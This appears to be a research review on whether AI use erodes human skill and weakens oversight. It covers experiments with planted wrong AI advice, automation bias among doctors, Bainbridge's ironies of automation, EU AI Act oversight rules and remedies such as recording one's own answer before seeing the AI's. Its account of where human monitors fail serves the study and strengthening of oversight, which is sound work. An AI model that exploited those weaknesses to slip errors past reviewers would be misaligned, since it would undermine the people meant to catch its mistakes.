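2. People with less skill catch fewer of AI's errors.
3. When people catch fewer errors, oversight gets worse.

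In several randomised trials, people who practised with a chatbot that gave answers learned less than people who practised alone, though other trials found gains. The evidence that experienced doctors and pilots lose skills they already have is weaker.

Comparing experts with novices can't show that lower skill makes people miss more errors, because the two groups differ in more than skill. A better test would randomly assign some people to extra training, then count how many planted mistakes each group finds in AI output.

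If a person is the last check on an AI's output, catching fewer errors means worse oversight almost by definition. But in other cases a later software test may catch what the person missed, and an overseer who rejects a lot of AI output may also reject much that was right.

People can also accept wrong answers that they still have the skill to catch. This over-reliance can begin the first time someone uses a tool, and it needs a different remedy from skill loss.

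### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a supervisory skill. Tamkin works for the AI company Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there. They had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

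In two pilot studies, 25% to 35% of people used AI when they weren't supposed to. Shen and Tamkin therefore recruited from a different platform and checked recordings of people's screens.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The widely quoted "17% lower" is a difference in percentage points; in relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, which could be chance.

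The quiz asked people to find errors in code, explain what code does and answer questions about concepts. The gap between those who had worked with AI and those who had worked without it was largest on finding errors, the skill most relevant to checking AI-written code. One likely reason is practice, since the median programmer working without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median programmer using it. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, and the quiz had only 14 questions, so the order of the gaps could easily be due to chance.

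Nobody in the experiment had used Trio before, so the AI group failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had. Participants took the quiz immediately afterwards and didn't have to find mistakes in real AI output. The result supports the claim that AI use can hinder people from learning a skill that overseers need, but it doesn't show that overseers would miss more errors at work.

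Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
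| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who had it fix their code repeatedly may have been struggling already, so this gap doesn't show that asking for explanations prevents the harm. The reported results imply a standard deviation of a little over 20 points, so splitting any such group into higher and lower scorers would produce a gap of about 35 points. The gap between the usage patterns is about 37 points, which means they separate high scorers from low scorers almost perfectly, whatever the reason. Anthropic acknowledges that this part of the analysis doesn't establish a causal link.

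Comparing people only within each group can be misleading. The group without AI spent more time writing code and scored higher. Yet within each group, people who spent more time coding scored lower, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to experienced programmers working faster. A reader who saw only the within-group results might conclude that spending less time coding helps people learn.

### Wrong advice on purpose

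Researchers can study over-reliance by randomizing whether an AI system's advice is right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, the pen costs 50 cents, not $1.

In one experiment, 359 people answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. Of these people, 121 worked without AI and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each question. People without the chatbot got 46% right. Those who could consult it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. The same people saw both kinds of answer within minutes, so a lasting loss of skill can't explain the gap between 71% and 32%.

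Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong went along with it about 80% of the time. But many of them would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. A better estimate comes from the group without AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall, and people consulted the chatbot on 53% of those questions. If its presence made no difference when people didn't consult it, the effect when they did was:

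14.3 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 27 points

When people followed the chatbot's wrong answer, it misled them in roughly a third of cases. In the rest, they would probably have been wrong without it.

Another of their experiments, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But they also did much better on a question without the chatbot (64% against 42%). Relative to that question, wrong advice lowered their scores by about 19 points and the others' scores by about 12. Chance could explain that difference, but there is no sign that money and feedback made people less vulnerable to bad advice. They may have rejected more of it simply because they worked harder. Most overseers also don't find out within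 seconds whether they were right.

AI can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which every doctor had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. One randomly chosen group got error-free suggestions, while the other got some suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

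The errors in the AI's advice lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 percentage points, according to the announcement of a talk at KAUST, a Saudi university, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026). The comparison group had good AI advice, although the announcement describes it as having no assistance. The 14 points therefore combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of any benefit from good advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the same comparison gives a gap of about 40 points, only 14 of which are harm from bad advice. Because every doctor in the trial had taken the course, the results show that it didn't make them immune to bad advice, but not whether it helped.

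### Did expertise protect people?

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

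| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience seems to have helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. A hospital that judged its radiologists by their results with a reliable AI system would therefore learn little about which of them could catch the system's mistakes.

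*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave stronger protection. Nine doctors read the same brain scans with and without AI. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of scans that inexperienced doctors rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For the very experienced doctors, it stayed at 63%. But each experience level had only three doctors, so one expert who was unusually willing to overrule the software could make a large difference.

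These doctors' levels of experience weren't randomly assigned. Those who found the work hard may have left the field, and senior doctors may feel freer to disagree with a machine. The results for measured ability are also mixed. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, but test scores didn't predict this in the second.

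Skilled judgment also doesn't help if people don't act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists classified breast scans and chose what to do next. In 19% of the cases they classified correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to match the AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone before they saw an AI system's answer and its sources. In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The doctors gave up the correct answer in 17 of these cases, and in 15 of the 17 they thought that at least one source supported the AI. But the researchers didn't plant the AI's errors, so the wrong answers with convincing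 sources may also have been more plausible in other ways.

### A warning from 1983

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described much of this problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But a person who only watches gets no practice, and she needs more skill than before when she takes over, because something unusual has probably gone wrong. Bainbridge also reported a concern that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those operators' skills.

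Besides lost skill, she describes a problem with attention. Even highly motivated people can't watch a screen effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the screen instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

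Bainbridge's most troubling point is that if a factory installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. Many office workers now have a milder version of it, since they check AI's drafts instead of writing their own.

She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely practise on real failures.

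### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

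These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

The two articles address both skill and over-reliance, but they don't require employers to measure how many errors their overseers catch or to give them regular practice without AI. An employer could appoint qualified overseers, warn them about automation bias and never find out that they miss most of the system's mistakes.

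### Choosing a remedy

Suppose an office's AI system makes 200 mistakes a month. Half go to overseers who use AI heavily in their other work, and these overseers catch 40% of the mistakes they review. The other half go to light users, who catch 70%. The office therefore misses 60 + 30 = 90 mistakes a month.

The heavy users may be worse because they were less skilled to begin with (selection), because reliance has weakened their skill (causation), or because they are equally skilled but accept too much of what they see (over-reliance). The office could respond in three ways:

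- Test everyone without AI, and give all the checking to people who do well.
- Have overseers regularly do the work themselves, without AI.
- Change the software so that overseers record their own answer before they see the AI's.

If each remedy completely removes the problem it is meant for and does nothing else, these are the mistakes that the office misses each month:

| Why heavy users catch less | No change | Test without AI | Practice without AI | Own answer first |
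|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 90 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Reliance weakened their skill | 90 | 60 at first | 60 | 90 |
| Over-reliance | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 |

If over-reliance is the problem, testing people without AI achieves nothing, because heavy users pass as easily as light users. If reliance weakens skill, the test helps only until the new overseers come to rely on AI too. If they all declined to the heavy users' level, the office would miss 120 mistakes a month, more than when it started. Regular practice can't refresh a skill that never formed, so the equivalent for trainees is to learn the work without AI first.

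All three causes may contribute, but the office can find out roughly how much each one does. It could plant mistakes in a set of test cases and have each overseer record her own answer before seeing the AI's in some cases, and see the AI's answer from the start in others. An overseer who catches 70% of the mistakes the first way and 40% the second is over-relying on the AI, while one who catches 40% both ways probably lacks skill. To tell whether she lost the skill or never had it, the office would need her earlier scores and a comparison with people who don't use AI.

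Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting mistakes in a separate test avoids that loss of trust. The test should include long runs of correct answers, because people who expect a mistake in every third case will check more carefully than they do at work.

The remedies for over-reliance also have limits. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study recorded their own answers first but still gave up more than a third of the correct ones when the AI was wrong. Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

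The timing of AI suggestions may matter more when people have to search for something. When AI suggestions wrongly cleared mammograms that contained cancer, the share of cancers radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Letting radiologists finish their own search before they see the suggestion might prevent some of this. Personal feedback is another option, since the messages Maier and colleagues tested made people ask for fewer answers.

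The evidence is mixed on whether giving overseers more time would help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, whether or not they were under time pressure. Time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but didn't clearly make them worse at telling its good advice from bad.

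### When AI is better than its overseers

All these remedies make sense only if people's unaided judgement is worth protecting, which becomes less clear as AI outperforms people at more tasks. Suppose an AI system is right in 980 of 1,000 cases and its overseer would be right in 900 on her own. If she always replaced its answers with hers, errors would rise from 20 to 100. *AI Consilium* also cites trials in which doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

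Relying on AI can improve accuracy even when it causes some errors. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI's answers led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones, and their overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. An overseer who rejected all AI advice would have avoided those 23 errors but left the other 110 uncorrected.

Perhaps oversight should therefore depend less on what people can do alone. Programmers already run automatic tests instead of reading every line of code. With formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, so a person can trust the result without being able to write either the program or the proof. Institutions can also help, for instance through independent audits and reports of past failures. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 of the EU AI Act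 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. If each person misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. The second person helps much less if the same convincing AI output misleads them both.

This argument is strong for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a person can oversee a calculator without being good at long division. The argument is weaker for a medical diagnosis or a hiring decision, which no proof checker can confirm.

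Someone must also still judge the checking tools, as Bainbridge pointed out about alarms. Suppose a payroll program is proven to follow its specification, but the specification leaves out overtime. The program will underpay anyone who works overtime, and the proof will still be valid. Somebody has to understand payroll to notice the mistake. A second AI system reviewing the specification may catch it, but then somebody has to decide how far to trust that system, especially if it learned from the same data as the first.

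A person who is less accurate than the AI can still help catch its errors by judging cases unaided. If the overseer who is right 90% of the time sends every disagreement for a closer look instead of replacing the AI's answers with her own, she will flag about 116 of the 1,000 cases. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, these will include 18 of its 20 errors. Her judgement loses this value if she has learned to agree with the AI or can no longer form an opinion without it.

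Better checking tools could mean that fewer people need such skills, and could change which skills they need. An employer might let most of its programmers hand routine coding to AI while a smaller group keeps coding regularly so that it can examine specifications and investigate failures. But Bainbridge argued that people acquire a working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing whether it works. If she is right, the people who judge the tools will need to have done some of the work themselves, so the employer will have to keep giving some beginners work that AI could do faster.
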